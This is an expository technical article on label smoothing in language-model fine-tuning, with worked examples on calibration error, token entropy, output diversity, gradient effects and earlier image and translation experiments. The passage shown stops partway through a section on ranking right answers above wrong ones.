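# Label smoothing in language model fine-tuning: effects on calibration, output diversity and accuracy

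## Label smoothing, calibration and output diversity: the basic ideas

Label smoothing is a technique for training neural networks that choose among a fixed set of options, such as the kinds of object in a photograph or the possible next words of a sentence. Ordinary training assigns the recorded answer a probability of 1 and every other option 0. Label smoothing takes a small share of that probability, usually a tenth, and spreads it evenly over all the options. Engineers used it first in image classification and then in machine translation. Since 2025 researchers have also been testing it in the fine-tuning of large language models, when developers train a general-purpose model on example prompts and responses. Fine-tuning can make a model more confident than its accuracy warrants and narrow the range of what it writes. Label smoothing takes little effort to try against both problems, but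 how much it helps depends largely on which words receive the extra probability.

### Next-token prediction and supervised fine-tuning

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. It assigns a probability to every possible next word. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, though most English tokens are whole words. To produce text, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

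Take the prompt "Name a fruit." with the response "apple", and suppose that the whole vocabulary consists of five words: apple, pear, plum, of, seven. The network first computes a raw score for each word, called a logit. Let the logits be 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit z and dividing by the total:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)), with the sum running over every word w in the vocabulary.

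This gives apple 0.654, pear 0.241, plum 0.089, of 0.012 and seven 0.004. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, compares these probabilities p with a target distribution q:

loss = −Σ q(v) ln p(v).

When the target puts all the probability on the observed word, only one term of the loss is nonzero. The loss is then minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives "apple", which is −ln 0.654, or about 0.42. Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce the loss. For a longer response, the loss is the sum of the losses at each token.

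Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies this procedure to a model that has already learned from a very large body of text, using new data made up of prompts paired with responses. When the prompts are instructions, SFT is usually called instruction tuning. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, explain that the prompt serves as fixed context and the loss counts only the response tokens. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, describe each position in the response as a classification problem with one class for each token in the vocabulary. Label smoothing, a technique from image classification, can therefore be applied to language models.

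With a single recorded response, the loss depends only on the probability of "apple". The loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes to "pear", which is also correct, or to "seven", which is nonsense. A pretrained model that gives "pear" a probability of 0.241 has learned that it is a plausible answer, but fine-tuning on "apple" alone lowers that probability along with the rest. Klypa and Cherednichenko write that on a small dataset, cross-entropy favours the few observed responses over other plausible ones.

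A related effect makes models overconfident. The model in the example already ranks "apple" first. Raising its probability from 0.654 to 0.99 changes no answer, but it cuts the loss from 0.42 to 0.01, so training keeps raising it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains overconfidence in classifiers this way. Once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can still lower the loss by becoming more certain. It then stays as certain on new examples, without a matching gain in accuracy. In fine-tuned language models, Huang and colleagues reported overconfidence, and Klypa and Cherednichenko reported narrower output.

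### The smoothed target

Label smoothing leaves the model and the loss function as they are and changes the target q. The smoothing rate ε (some papers write α or β) is the share of probability that the target spreads evenly. With V tokens in the vocabulary, the target becomes

q(v) = 1 − ε + ε/V for the observed token, and q(v) = ε/V for every other token.

*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), a review, defines label smoothing for text in this form. With a five-word vocabulary and ε = 0.1, each word receives a target probability of 0.1/5 = 0.02, and the observed word receives an additional 0.9, for a total of 0.92.

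| Word | Logit | Model's probability | Ordinary target | Smoothed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 3 | 0.654 | 1 | 0.92 |
| pear | 2 | 0.241 | 0 | 0.02 |
| plum | 1 | 0.089 | 0 | 0.02 |
| of | −1 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.02 |
| seven | −2 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.02 |

The loss for the same model rises from 0.42 to 0.66, because every word now contributes a term. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the smoothed target, so raising the probability of "apple" above 0.92 increases it. The target gives "pear" and "seven" the same probability.

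Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) introduced label smoothing to modern deep learning in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*. They were training a network to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet competition. They observed that under the ordinary target, the loss keeps falling as the correct logit rises above the others, because no finite logit brings the probability to 1. They expected this to make the network fit its training set too closely and adapt poorly because it was too confident. Their smoothed target is the average label that would result from replacing the true label, with probability ε, with one drawn at random from the full list. With ε = 0.1, label smoothing lowered their error rates by about 0.2 percentage points.

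*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) describes label smoothing as a technique from the 1980s that Szegedy's group rediscovered independently. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) gives as one advantage that it never encourages a network to choose a wrong class on the training set and only reduces the confidence in the right one. In the table above, for example, "apple" still has by far the highest value.

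Label smoothing came to text through machine translation. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) presented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and trained it with ε = 0.1. On English-to-German development data, smoothing worsened perplexity but slightly improved the BLEU score, a result that recurs in later work. Perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, rose from 4.67 to 4.92, which means the model assigned lower probability to the reference translations. BLEU, which measures how far the words and phrases of a translation overlap with a human one, rose from 25.3 to 25.8.

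Their shared vocabulary had about 37,000 tokens, far more than the toy example, so smoothing gives each token a probability of only about 0.0000027 and leaves the observed one with almost exactly 0.9. If 100 of those tokens could sensibly begin an answer, they would get less than 0.3% of the probability that smoothing redistributes. The rest goes to the tail, the many tokens that are each very unlikely in the context.

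In preference training, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO), "label smoothing" means softening the label that records which of two responses a person preferred, rather than softening next-token targets. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024) smooth preference labels in this way in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*.

### Calibration and its measurement

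A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. In an example from Guo and colleagues, about 80 of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. On a multiple-choice question, confidence is simply the probability the model gives to the option it picks. Huang and colleagues measured calibration on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. A paragraph of free text has no comparable single measure of confidence.

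The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. Four answers have confidences of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, and two of those are right. The other six have confidences of 0.85, 0.85, 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95, and four of those are right.

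| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 |
| above 0.5 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.6 × 0.23 = 0.14 |

The ECE is 0.04 + 0.14 = 0.18. The model is somewhat underconfident in its low-confidence answers and badly overconfident in its high-confidence ones.

ECE depends on how the answers are binned. Putting all ten answers in a single bin would give an average confidence of 0.70, an accuracy of 0.60 and an ECE of only 0.10, because the two errors partly cancel. ECE figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the binning is the same. A low ECE also does not imply that a model is accurate. A model that guesses at random among four options and always gives a confidence of 0.25 will have an ECE close to zero on a large test.

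### From probabilities to text

A model's output depends on both its token probabilities and its decoding method, the rule for picking tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps several partial outputs (Vaswani and colleagues kept four), extends them all at each step, retains the highest-scoring ones and finally returns the best complete output. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different responses.

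Temperature and top-p adjust sampling. Temperature divides the logits by a number T before the softmax. At T = 0.5, the probability of "apple" rises from 0.654 to 0.87. At T = 2, it falls to 0.46, and the combined probability of "of" and "seven" rises from under 2% to about 10%. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold p and draws only from those. With p = 0.9, "apple" and "pear" add up to only 0.895, so the set also includes "plum" but excludes the nonsense words "of" and "seven". Top-k sampling is simpler and always keeps the same number of tokens.

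Tokens are cut off because the softmax never outputs an exact zero. Every unsuitable token keeps some probability, and plain sampling will eventually pick one. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) calls this part of the distribution the "unreliable tail". Small probabilities add up over a long response. If unsuitable tokens hold 1.6% of the probability at each step, as "of" and "seven" do in the example, a response of 200 tokens has about a 96% chance of containing at least one. A lecture in University of Washington's *Large Language Models* illustrates the result with an example in which plain sampling continues "The city of Paris is" with "accordion Tuesday gravel". According to *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced nucleus sampling, most of the probability at each step falls on between one and a thousand candidates.

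This matters for label smoothing because the smoothed target adds probability to the tail. The effect on the generated text can range from harmful to none, depending on the decoder. A model that exactly matched the smoothed target for "Name a fruit." would produce "of" or "seven" in 4% of plain samples. Under top-p sampling with p = 0.9, it would answer "apple" every time, because the probability of "apple" is 0.92, which exceeds the threshold.

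### Token entropy, response diversity and pass@k

The word "diversity" covers several quantities in this literature, and a change in one need not show up in the others.

Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v).

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln V, when all V tokens are equally likely. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. The model in the example has an entropy of 0.91 nats, against a maximum of 1.61 for five words. Researchers describe a whole response by averaging entropy over its tokens. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, averages over greedily decoded responses of up to 128 tokens.

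Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, but not which words receive the probability. The smoothed target, with 0.92 on "apple" and 0.02 on each of the other words, has an entropy of 0.39 nats. A distribution with 0.87 on "apple" and 0.13 on "pear" has the same entropy to two decimal places. Out of 100 samples, the second distribution gives about 13 pears and no nonsense, while the smoothed target gives about four plausible alternatives ("pear" or "plum") and four nonsensical ones ("of" or "seven"). *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) makes the same point in a formal remark. It states that smoothing raises entropy by adding probability across the entire vocabulary, whether or not the tokens are correct, and that entropy is a useful diagnostic only when it reflects a small set of plausible continuations. Fine-tuning usually stops before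 a model matches its target exactly, so finding where a real model puts the added probability requires measurement.

Researchers measure response diversity by sampling several complete responses to one prompt and comparing their wording or meaning. Self-BLEU applies the BLEU overlap score to responses from the same model, so a lower value means more varied wording. The Distinct score from NoveltyBench, a set of prompts that invite many different answers, uses a trained classifier to judge whether responses differ in substance. Klypa and Cherednichenko report both scores. A model can have high token entropy but little variety in content if, for example, it splits probability between "big" and "large" in every sentence but tells the same story each time.

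Diversity in wording can even rise while diversity in meaning falls. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 responses per prompt from versions of the open Olmo 3 model before and after its further training. On story-writing prompts, the version trained to reason step by step used more varied vocabulary, with its lexical score rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but its stories became more alike in meaning, with the average distance between them falling from 0.54 to 0.20. Researchers who report only one kind of score could therefore conclude that the same model had become more diverse or less diverse, depending on the score.

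Success over many samples is a further quantity, and it applies where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. For code, where *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) lists it as a principal measure, a correct solution is one that passes all the unit tests, the small programs that check its behaviour. The standard estimate draws n samples, counts the c correct ones, and computes the chance that a random choice of k among the n includes at least one of them:

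pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With ten samples, three of them correct, and k = 5, this gives 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, gives 0.83. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the estimator, shows that the obvious formula comes out too low on average.

Pass@k mixes variety with accuracy. A model that gives the same correct solution every time gets a perfect score with no diversity, and a model whose attempts are unreliable but varied can score almost as high. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that the base model was right in 56% of single attempts and the reasoning version in 93%, yet both solved between 94% and 97% of the problems at least once in 16 tries. For this reason, Klypa and Cherednichenko track the average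 success rate alongside pass@k. If pass@k rises while the average stays flat, the model is solving problems it used to miss altogether, and greater variety is the more likely explanation.

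## What the smoothed loss does to next-token probabilities

The smoothed target is a weighted mix of the ordinary target and a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and the training loss splits in the same proportions. Writing y for the observed token,

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) × [−ln p(y)] + ε × [−(1/V) Σ ln p(v)].

The part weighted 1 − ε is the ordinary cross-entropy. The part weighted ε is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution u to the model, which averages −ln p(v) over every token in the vocabulary, whether or not the token makes sense in the context. In the "Name a fruit." example, the ordinary part is 0.42 and the uniform part is 2.82. Most of the uniform part comes from "of" and "seven", whose −ln p(v) values are 4.42 and 5.42. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the smoothed loss is 0.66.

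Replacing −ln p(v) with its definition in terms of logits gives a form that is easier to interpret:

smoothed loss = −ln p(y) + ε × [z(y) − average logit].

Label smoothing therefore adds a penalty to the ordinary loss, proportional to how far the observed token's logit is above the average logit. In the example, the average logit is 0.6, the observed token's logit is 2.4 above it, and the penalty is 0.24.

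### The gradient on each logit

Because the target probabilities add up to 1, the loss also equals ln Σ exp(z(w)) − Σ q(v) z(v). Its derivative with respect to the logit of token k is

p(k) − q(k),

the predicted probability minus the target probability. Gradient descent moves against the derivative. It raises a logit when the model's probability is below the target and lowers it when the probability is above. The table gives the size of this push, q − p, for the five words.

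| Word | Model's probability | Push, ordinary target | Push, smoothed target (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.654 | +0.346 | +0.266 |
| pear | 0.241 | −0.241 | −0.221 |
| plum | 0.089 | −0.089 | −0.069 |
| of | 0.012 | −0.012 | +0.008 |
| seven | 0.004 | −0.004 | +0.016 |

Smoothing weakens the upward push on "apple", but training still pushes "pear" down almost as hard as before. Smoothing raises only "of" and "seven", because only they are below their target of 0.02. Once the probability of "apple" passes 0.92, training pushes it down. This turning point is 1 − ε + ε/V, which is practically 1 − ε in a large vocabulary.

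The ordinary target sets no limit on the observed token's logit, whereas label smoothing gives each training example a finite best logit. With two classes and ε = 0.1, the best gap between the logits is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. In *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) showed that when linear classifiers are trained with finite targets like this, their logits cluster around the target value. For normally distributed data, they proved that the direction of the best classifier depends only on the data, so the strength of the smoothing changes the classifier's confidence but not its accuracy. The output layer of a language model is also linear, but fine-tuning usually changes the layers beneath it too, so the proof does not carry over directly.

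When the model's top choice is wrong, the penalty on z(y) can reinforce the error. *MaxSup* (2025) splits this penalty into a regularization term, made up of the gaps between the observed logit and those below it, and an error amplification term, made up of the gaps to those above it. Suppose the recorded answer were "pear" and the logits stayed the same. The gap between "pear" and the higher-scoring "apple" would count as −1 in the penalty, so this part of the loss would fall as "apple" moved further ahead. An image classifier tested in *MaxSup* reached 75.98% accuracy with only the regularization term and about 73.7% with only the error amplification term.

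In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, label smoothing gives each token other than the observed one only a hundred-thousandth of the smoothing weight ε, so it adds very little upward push to that token's logit. Its main effect is to weaken the upward push on the observed token by about ε at every position, whether the model is right or wrong. This holds down the top logit when the model is right, but not when it is wrong, because the top logit then belongs to another token. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) derives this asymmetry. Selective classification means answering only when confidence is high, so lowering confidence mainly on correct answers makes them harder to separate from wrong ones.

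### The optimum for a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens

If the logits could take any values, the model with the lowest loss would reproduce the smoothed target exactly, because the gradients on the logits are all zero only when the model's distribution p equals the smoothed target q.

The Llama 3 models, which Huang and colleagues fine-tuned in their experiments, have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. With ε = 0.1 and one observed response, the optimum gives the observed token a probability of about 0.9 and every other token 0.1/128,256, or about 7.8 × 10⁻⁷. The gap between the observed logit and each of the others is ln(0.9 / (7.8 × 10⁻⁷)), or about 14. The entropy is

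−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln(7.8 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 0.09 + 1.41 = 1.50 nats.

The smoothed optimum has higher entropy than an even choice among four words, which has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. However, the added probability does not favor plausible alternatives. Plain sampling from this distribution would draw about one token in ten from the tail.

Entropy is so high here because it grows with the number of tokens that share the probability. For small ε it is close to h(ε) + ε ln V, where V is the vocabulary size and h(ε) is the entropy of a choice between two outcomes with probabilities ε and 1 − ε. Spreading the same 0.1 evenly over ten good alternatives would give only 0.56 nats, so a target that identified the sensible answers would have much lower entropy than the uniformly smoothed one.

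| ε | Observed token | Each other token | Logit gap | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 16.4 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 14.7 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 14.0 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 13.1 | 2.85 |

The logit gap stays large and barely changes as ε varies. A gap of 14 makes the observed token more than a million times as probable as any other single token. With five classes, the same smoothing rate would limit those odds to 46 to 1, and with the 1,000 ImageNet categories, to about 9,000 to 1. Smoothing therefore allows higher odds against any single alternative as the vocabulary grows. On a multiple-choice question where only the letters A to D count, a model at the optimum would give 0.9 to one letter and 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ to each of the others. Rescaling the four probabilities to add up to 1 would put its confidence in that letter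 above 99.999%.

*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares uniform label smoothing with GCD, a soft target that depends on the model and the context. The paper fine-tunes Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on a tool-use task and tries five smoothing rates from 0.03 to 0.20. Uniform smoothing beat ordinary fine-tuning by about three percentage points at best, and did worse at some rates. GCD gave the highest accuracy on held-out examples, so raising the target's entropy cannot account for all of its advantage.

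### Contexts with several good continuations

The picture is better when the training data themselves contain more than one answer. Suppose that 60% of the responses to "Name a fruit." begin with "apple" and 40% with "pear". The average loss over these examples equals the loss against their average target, so the optimum becomes

p(v) = (1 − ε) q(v) + ε/V,

where q is now the distribution of answers in the data. With ε = 0.1 and 128,256 tokens, "apple" gets 0.54 and "pear" gets 0.36, plus 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ each. The ratio between them is still 1.5 to five decimal places. Entropy nevertheless rises from 0.67 to 2.11 nats, and the whole increase comes from probability that has moved into the tail.

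Even with unlimited data, then, a smoothed model does not recover the true probabilities, which makes it what statisticians call an inconsistent estimator. Yamasaki and Tanaka (2023), in *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification*, point out that this inconsistency follows from the usual reading of label smoothing as regularization. For logistic regression, they paired the smoothed loss with a corrected estimate of the probabilities. In the fruit example, the correction subtracts ε/V and divides by 1 − ε, which returns 0.6 and 0.4. Their corrected version used data less efficiently than ordinary logistic regression when the model's form was right, but was more robust when the form was wrong.

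At the optimum of the smoothed loss, the ratios between the probabilities of plausible answers are almost the same as without smoothing. A model at this optimum would therefore show nearly the same confidence on a multiple-choice question as one trained without smoothing, once the options' probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Any improvement on such a calibration test must come from outside this ideal case, which could happen because training stops early or because limits on the size of the logits carry over to questions the model has not seen.

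### Label smoothing and the confidence penalty

The confidence penalty discourages overconfidence more directly than label smoothing does, by rewarding the model's own entropy. *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (Meister, Salesky and Cotterell, 2020) showed that the two methods are the two extremes of one family of regularizers.

The family rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

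KL(a‖b) = Σ a(v) ln [a(v)/b(v)].

The order matters, because the distribution written first supplies the weights. Apart from constants, label smoothing adds KL(u‖p) to the ordinary loss, and the confidence penalty adds KL(p‖u):

KL(u‖p) = −(1/V) Σ ln p(v) − ln V

KL(p‖u) = ln V − H(p).

Both terms are zero when the model's distribution is uniform. Label smoothing gives every token the same weight, including tokens to which the model assigns almost no probability, whereas the confidence penalty weights each token by the model's probability for it. The next table shows how gradient descent on each term alone would change the five logits.

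| Word | Model's probability | Push from KL(u‖p), label smoothing | Push from KL(p‖u), confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.654 | −0.454 | −0.319 |
| pear | 0.241 | −0.041 | +0.123 |
| plum | 0.089 | +0.111 | +0.134 |
| of | 0.012 | +0.188 | +0.042 |
| seven | 0.004 | +0.196 | +0.020 |

The label smoothing term pushes hardest on "seven", the least likely word, and lowers "pear". The confidence penalty puts most of its upward push on "plum" and "pear". The contrast is greater in a large vocabulary. For a token with probability 10⁻⁹ in a context with an entropy of 1 nat, the push from KL(u‖p) is about 400 times the push from KL(p‖u), which approaches zero as the token's probability does.

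To connect the two ends, Meister and colleagues used a parameter, here written a, that runs from 0 to 1. The penalty at a given a is

J(a) = [H((1 − a)u + ap) − (1 − a)H(u) − aH(p)] / [a(1 − a)].

The numerator is the entropy gained by blending the uniform distribution u with the model's distribution p. As a approaches 0, the penalty becomes KL(p‖u), and as a approaches 1, it becomes KL(u‖p).

Meister and colleagues show that label smoothing rules out sparse distributions, which give some tokens a probability of exactly zero. Label smoothing adds a term −(1/V) ln p(v) for every token, where V is the vocabulary size. This term grows without limit as p(v) approaches zero, so no sparse distribution can minimize the smoothed loss. The other penalties stay finite even when some probabilities are zero. For any a strictly between 0 and 1, every entropy in the formula lies between 0 and ln V, and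 the confidence penalty cannot exceed ln V either. Meister and colleagues consider the inability to assign zero probability a defect for text generation, since part of what a model should learn is which words cannot come next.

A softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so in practice what matters is how small the tail probabilities become. Meister and colleagues compared trained models whose entropies matched to within 1%. With label smoothing, 38% of words had a probability below e⁻¹⁰ (about 0.000045), compared with 54% with the confidence penalty. Below e⁻¹⁵ (about 0.0000003), the shares were 0.0% and 0.7%. The difference is in the direction expected from the proof, but hardly any words fell below the lower threshold under either method.

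The confidence penalty does not identify good alternatives either. With a single recorded answer and unrestricted logits, its optimum also gives all the other tokens equal probability. Its advantage arises while training a pretrained model, which already ranks "pear" above "seven", because the penalty acts mainly on tokens that are already fairly likely. With careful tuning, Meister and colleagues got similar translation scores from both methods, though label smoothing worked well over a narrower range of strengths.

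### The theoretical case for better calibration

Huang and colleagues offer a three-part theoretical explanation of why label smoothing should preserve calibration during fine-tuning. The support differs between the parts.

Their Proposition 3.3 concerns the logit distance, which is the gap between the largest logit and each of the others. It states that the average of these gaps lies between two bounds set by KL(u‖p), up to additive constants. They adapted the proof from Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021), in *The Devil is in the Margin*. The relationship can be written exactly:

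−(1/V) Σ ln p(v) = average logit distance − ln p(top token).

In the example, the distances are 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5, which average 2.4. Adding the last term, 0.42, gives 2.82 for the uniform part of the loss. The last term always lies between 0 and ln V, which gives the bounds. When the model is confident, this term is close to zero, so the smoothing penalty is almost exactly the average logit distance. This part of the argument is proved for any softmax model.

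Treating label smoothing as a linear penalty on the distances between logits explains why it restrains overconfidence, but not whether it stops at the right level. The penalty is smallest when all logits are equal and the model gives every token the same probability. Liu and colleagues object that a linear penalty pushes towards this uninformative solution with constant force, however small the distances have become. They propose penalizing only distances above a chosen margin.

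Label smoothing can be interpreted as Bayesian maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, which picks the most probable parameters given the data and a prior belief (Proposition 3.4). Zhang and Sabuncu (2020) showed in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* that a particular Dirichlet prior reproduces the smoothed loss, and Huang and colleagues adapted their proof. A Dirichlet distribution is a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, and as a prior it acts like imaginary observations added to the data. For ε = 0.1, one real observation of "apple" is combined with a ninth of an imaginary observation, shared equally among all 128,256 tokens. The real observation therefore makes up 1/(1 + 1/9) = 0.9 of the total.

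The proof of this equivalence assumes that the prior is the same in every context. This is a strong assumption in language modelling, because the prior then gives "seven" the same probability as "pear" after "Name a fruit." Zhang and Sabuncu treat it as a weakness and propose using a trained model to supply a separate prior for each example.

The remaining part of the argument connects smoothing to the diversity of a model's features, the internal numbers from which it computes its logits. Huang and colleagues start from a bound in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2023) on classification and calibration error when test data differ from training data. As Huang and colleagues restate it, the bound contains the term

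d / σ_min,

where d is the number of features and σ_min is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix. That value approaches zero when one feature nearly duplicates a combination of the others, so more independent features give a lower bound. Huang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning makes features less diverse. They then argue that label smoothing, as a form of MAP estimation, makes them more diverse.

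The bound is of limited use. It assumes that the classifier adds up separate functions of each feature, that each feature has the same distribution in training and test data, and that every pair of features is jointly normal. It is also an upper limit, so a lower value need not mean a lower error. With features scaled to unit variance, σ_min is at most 1 and the term is at least d. Gemma2-2B, one of the models that Huang and colleagues tested, has a hidden size of 2,304, so the term is at least 2,304. The squared distance between two sets of probabilities can never exceed 2, so the bound rules out no possible error at this scale.

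The step from MAP estimation to diverse features is even weaker. Huang and colleagues support it by citing a mathematical study of clustering, *Analysis of the maximal posterior partition* (Rajkowski, 2016). Rajkowski proved that the most probable clusters in a certain statistical model barely touch one another. This result is about dividing data points into groups and doesn't involve neural network features or label smoothing. Rajkowski also warned that a badly chosen variance can split a single population into seemingly arbitrary clusters.

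*Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation* (Chi, Fan and Rudnicky, 2023) contains no theorem about label smoothing or diverse features, although Huang and colleagues write that it proves the same result for Transformers. The paper adjusts the temperature of the attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others, to help T5, an older family of language models, handle inputs longer than those in its training. Its analysis assumes that averaged attention scores follow a normal distribution and checks this with plots.

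The claim that label smoothing diversifies a model's features remains a conjecture, and some work suggests the opposite. Zhang and Sabuncu remark that the smoothed objective promotes uncertain predictions "but not confidence diversity", meaning variation between examples in the probability given to the correct label. *MaxSup* treats a collapse of internal representations as a problem caused by label smoothing. Neither result settles what happens to the features of a fine-tuned language model.

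### From the optimum to a real training run

The optima above are what training would reach if it ran to completion with unrestricted logits. But fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model that already has detailed preferences among tokens, and it often makes only a few passes over the data.

The upward push on any one tail token is also tiny, at most 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ with ε = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. For a token that starts at a probability of 10⁻⁹ to reach the smoothed target, its logit would have to rise by about 6.7 relative to the others. This would take more than eight million steps if each logit were a separate parameter and the step size were 1. The downward push on "pear", at 0.241, is about 300,000 times as strong as the upward push on a tail token.

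This calculation underestimates how much tail probabilities can rise, because the network does not store a separate logit for each context. It computes each logit by combining a hidden vector for the context with an output vector for the token. The small gradients on individual tokens' logits add up in the gradient on the hidden vector, where the uniform part of the target has a total weight of ε. A single change to the hidden vector can therefore raise the logits of many tail tokens together. AdamW, the optimizer Huang and colleagues used, can also turn small but steady gradients into sizeable steps, because it divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size.

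Meister and colleagues report the entropy of their translation models as a fraction of its maximum, ln V, which allows a rough check of how close training comes to the optimum. Applying the mixture formula to the entropy of the unsmoothed models, with ε = 0.1 and a vocabulary in the tens of thousands, gives a predicted entropy for the smoothed models.

| Translation data | Without smoothing | Predicted with ε = 0.1 | Measured with ε = 0.1 |
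|---|---|---|---|
| WMT'14 German–English | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| IWSLT'14 German–English | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| TED talks French–English | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The prediction assumes that the unsmoothed model's entropy equals the true uncertainty in the data, which is only approximately right. The formula still fits the large WMT dataset, but it overshoots on the other two. However, these models were trained with smoothing from the beginning.

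In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three language models on two instruction datasets each, with and without smoothing at ε = 0.1. They measured entropy on GlobalMMLU, a four-option test in 42 languages. Smoothing raised entropy in all six comparisons, by between 0.10 and 0.72 depending on the model and dataset. The units are presumably bits, since some of the entropy values exceed 1.39 nats, the maximum for four options. Each smoothed model still had lower entropy than the pretrained model it started from, which suggests that smoothing slowed the loss of uncertainty during fine-tuning.

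## Earlier experiments in image classification and translation

Label smoothing became known for its results on image classifiers and translation models trained from scratch. In the best-known experiments, reported in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019), smoothing lowered calibration error and raised translation scores, but it also removed information from the network's last layer. Later researchers found that classifiers trained with smoothing are worse at separating their right answers from their wrong ones.

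### Calibration error with and without smoothing

Müller and colleagues trained two image classifiers and an English-to-German translator, with and without smoothing, and measured ECE on validation data. One classifier sorted photographs into the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, and the other into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. For the translator, they scored about 10,000 next-token predictions, giving it the correct preceding words each time, so they did not test whether its probabilities for whole sentences were calibrated.

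They also tried temperature scaling on the models trained without smoothing. This method leaves the trained network unchanged and sets the softmax temperature T so that confidence matches accuracy.

| Task | Network | ECE, ordinary targets | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 0.150 | 0.021 (T = 1.9) | 0.024 (ε = 0.05) |
| ImageNet | Inception-v4 | 0.071 | 0.022 (T = 1.4) | 0.035 (ε = 0.1) |
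| English–German | Transformer | 0.056 | 0.018 (T = 1.13) | 0.019 (ε = 0.1) |

The unsmoothed CIFAR-100 classifier was overconfident across the whole range, so its ECE of 0.150 means its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average. Smoothing removed most of that excess but barely changed accuracy. With ε = 0.1, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100 and stayed at 80.9% on ImageNet.

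Temperature scaling did slightly better than label smoothing on all three tasks and required no retraining. Smoothing also needs an ε that suits the task. An ε of 0.1 happened to suit the translation model, and changing the temperature afterwards made its calibration worse.

Label smoothing can also improve calibration on images that differ from the training data. *MaxSup* includes a test on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with added noise, blur and other damage. Ordinary training gave an ECE of 0.26 and smoothing gave 0.16, while both models got about 35% of the images wrong.

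### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A model with a low ECE is not necessarily more confident when it is right. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.80, so its ECE is zero, but its confidence does not help identify the 20 errors. Model B gives its right answers 0.99 and its wrong answers 0.95. Its ECE is about 0.2, but a user can remove all the errors by rejecting every answer below 0.97.

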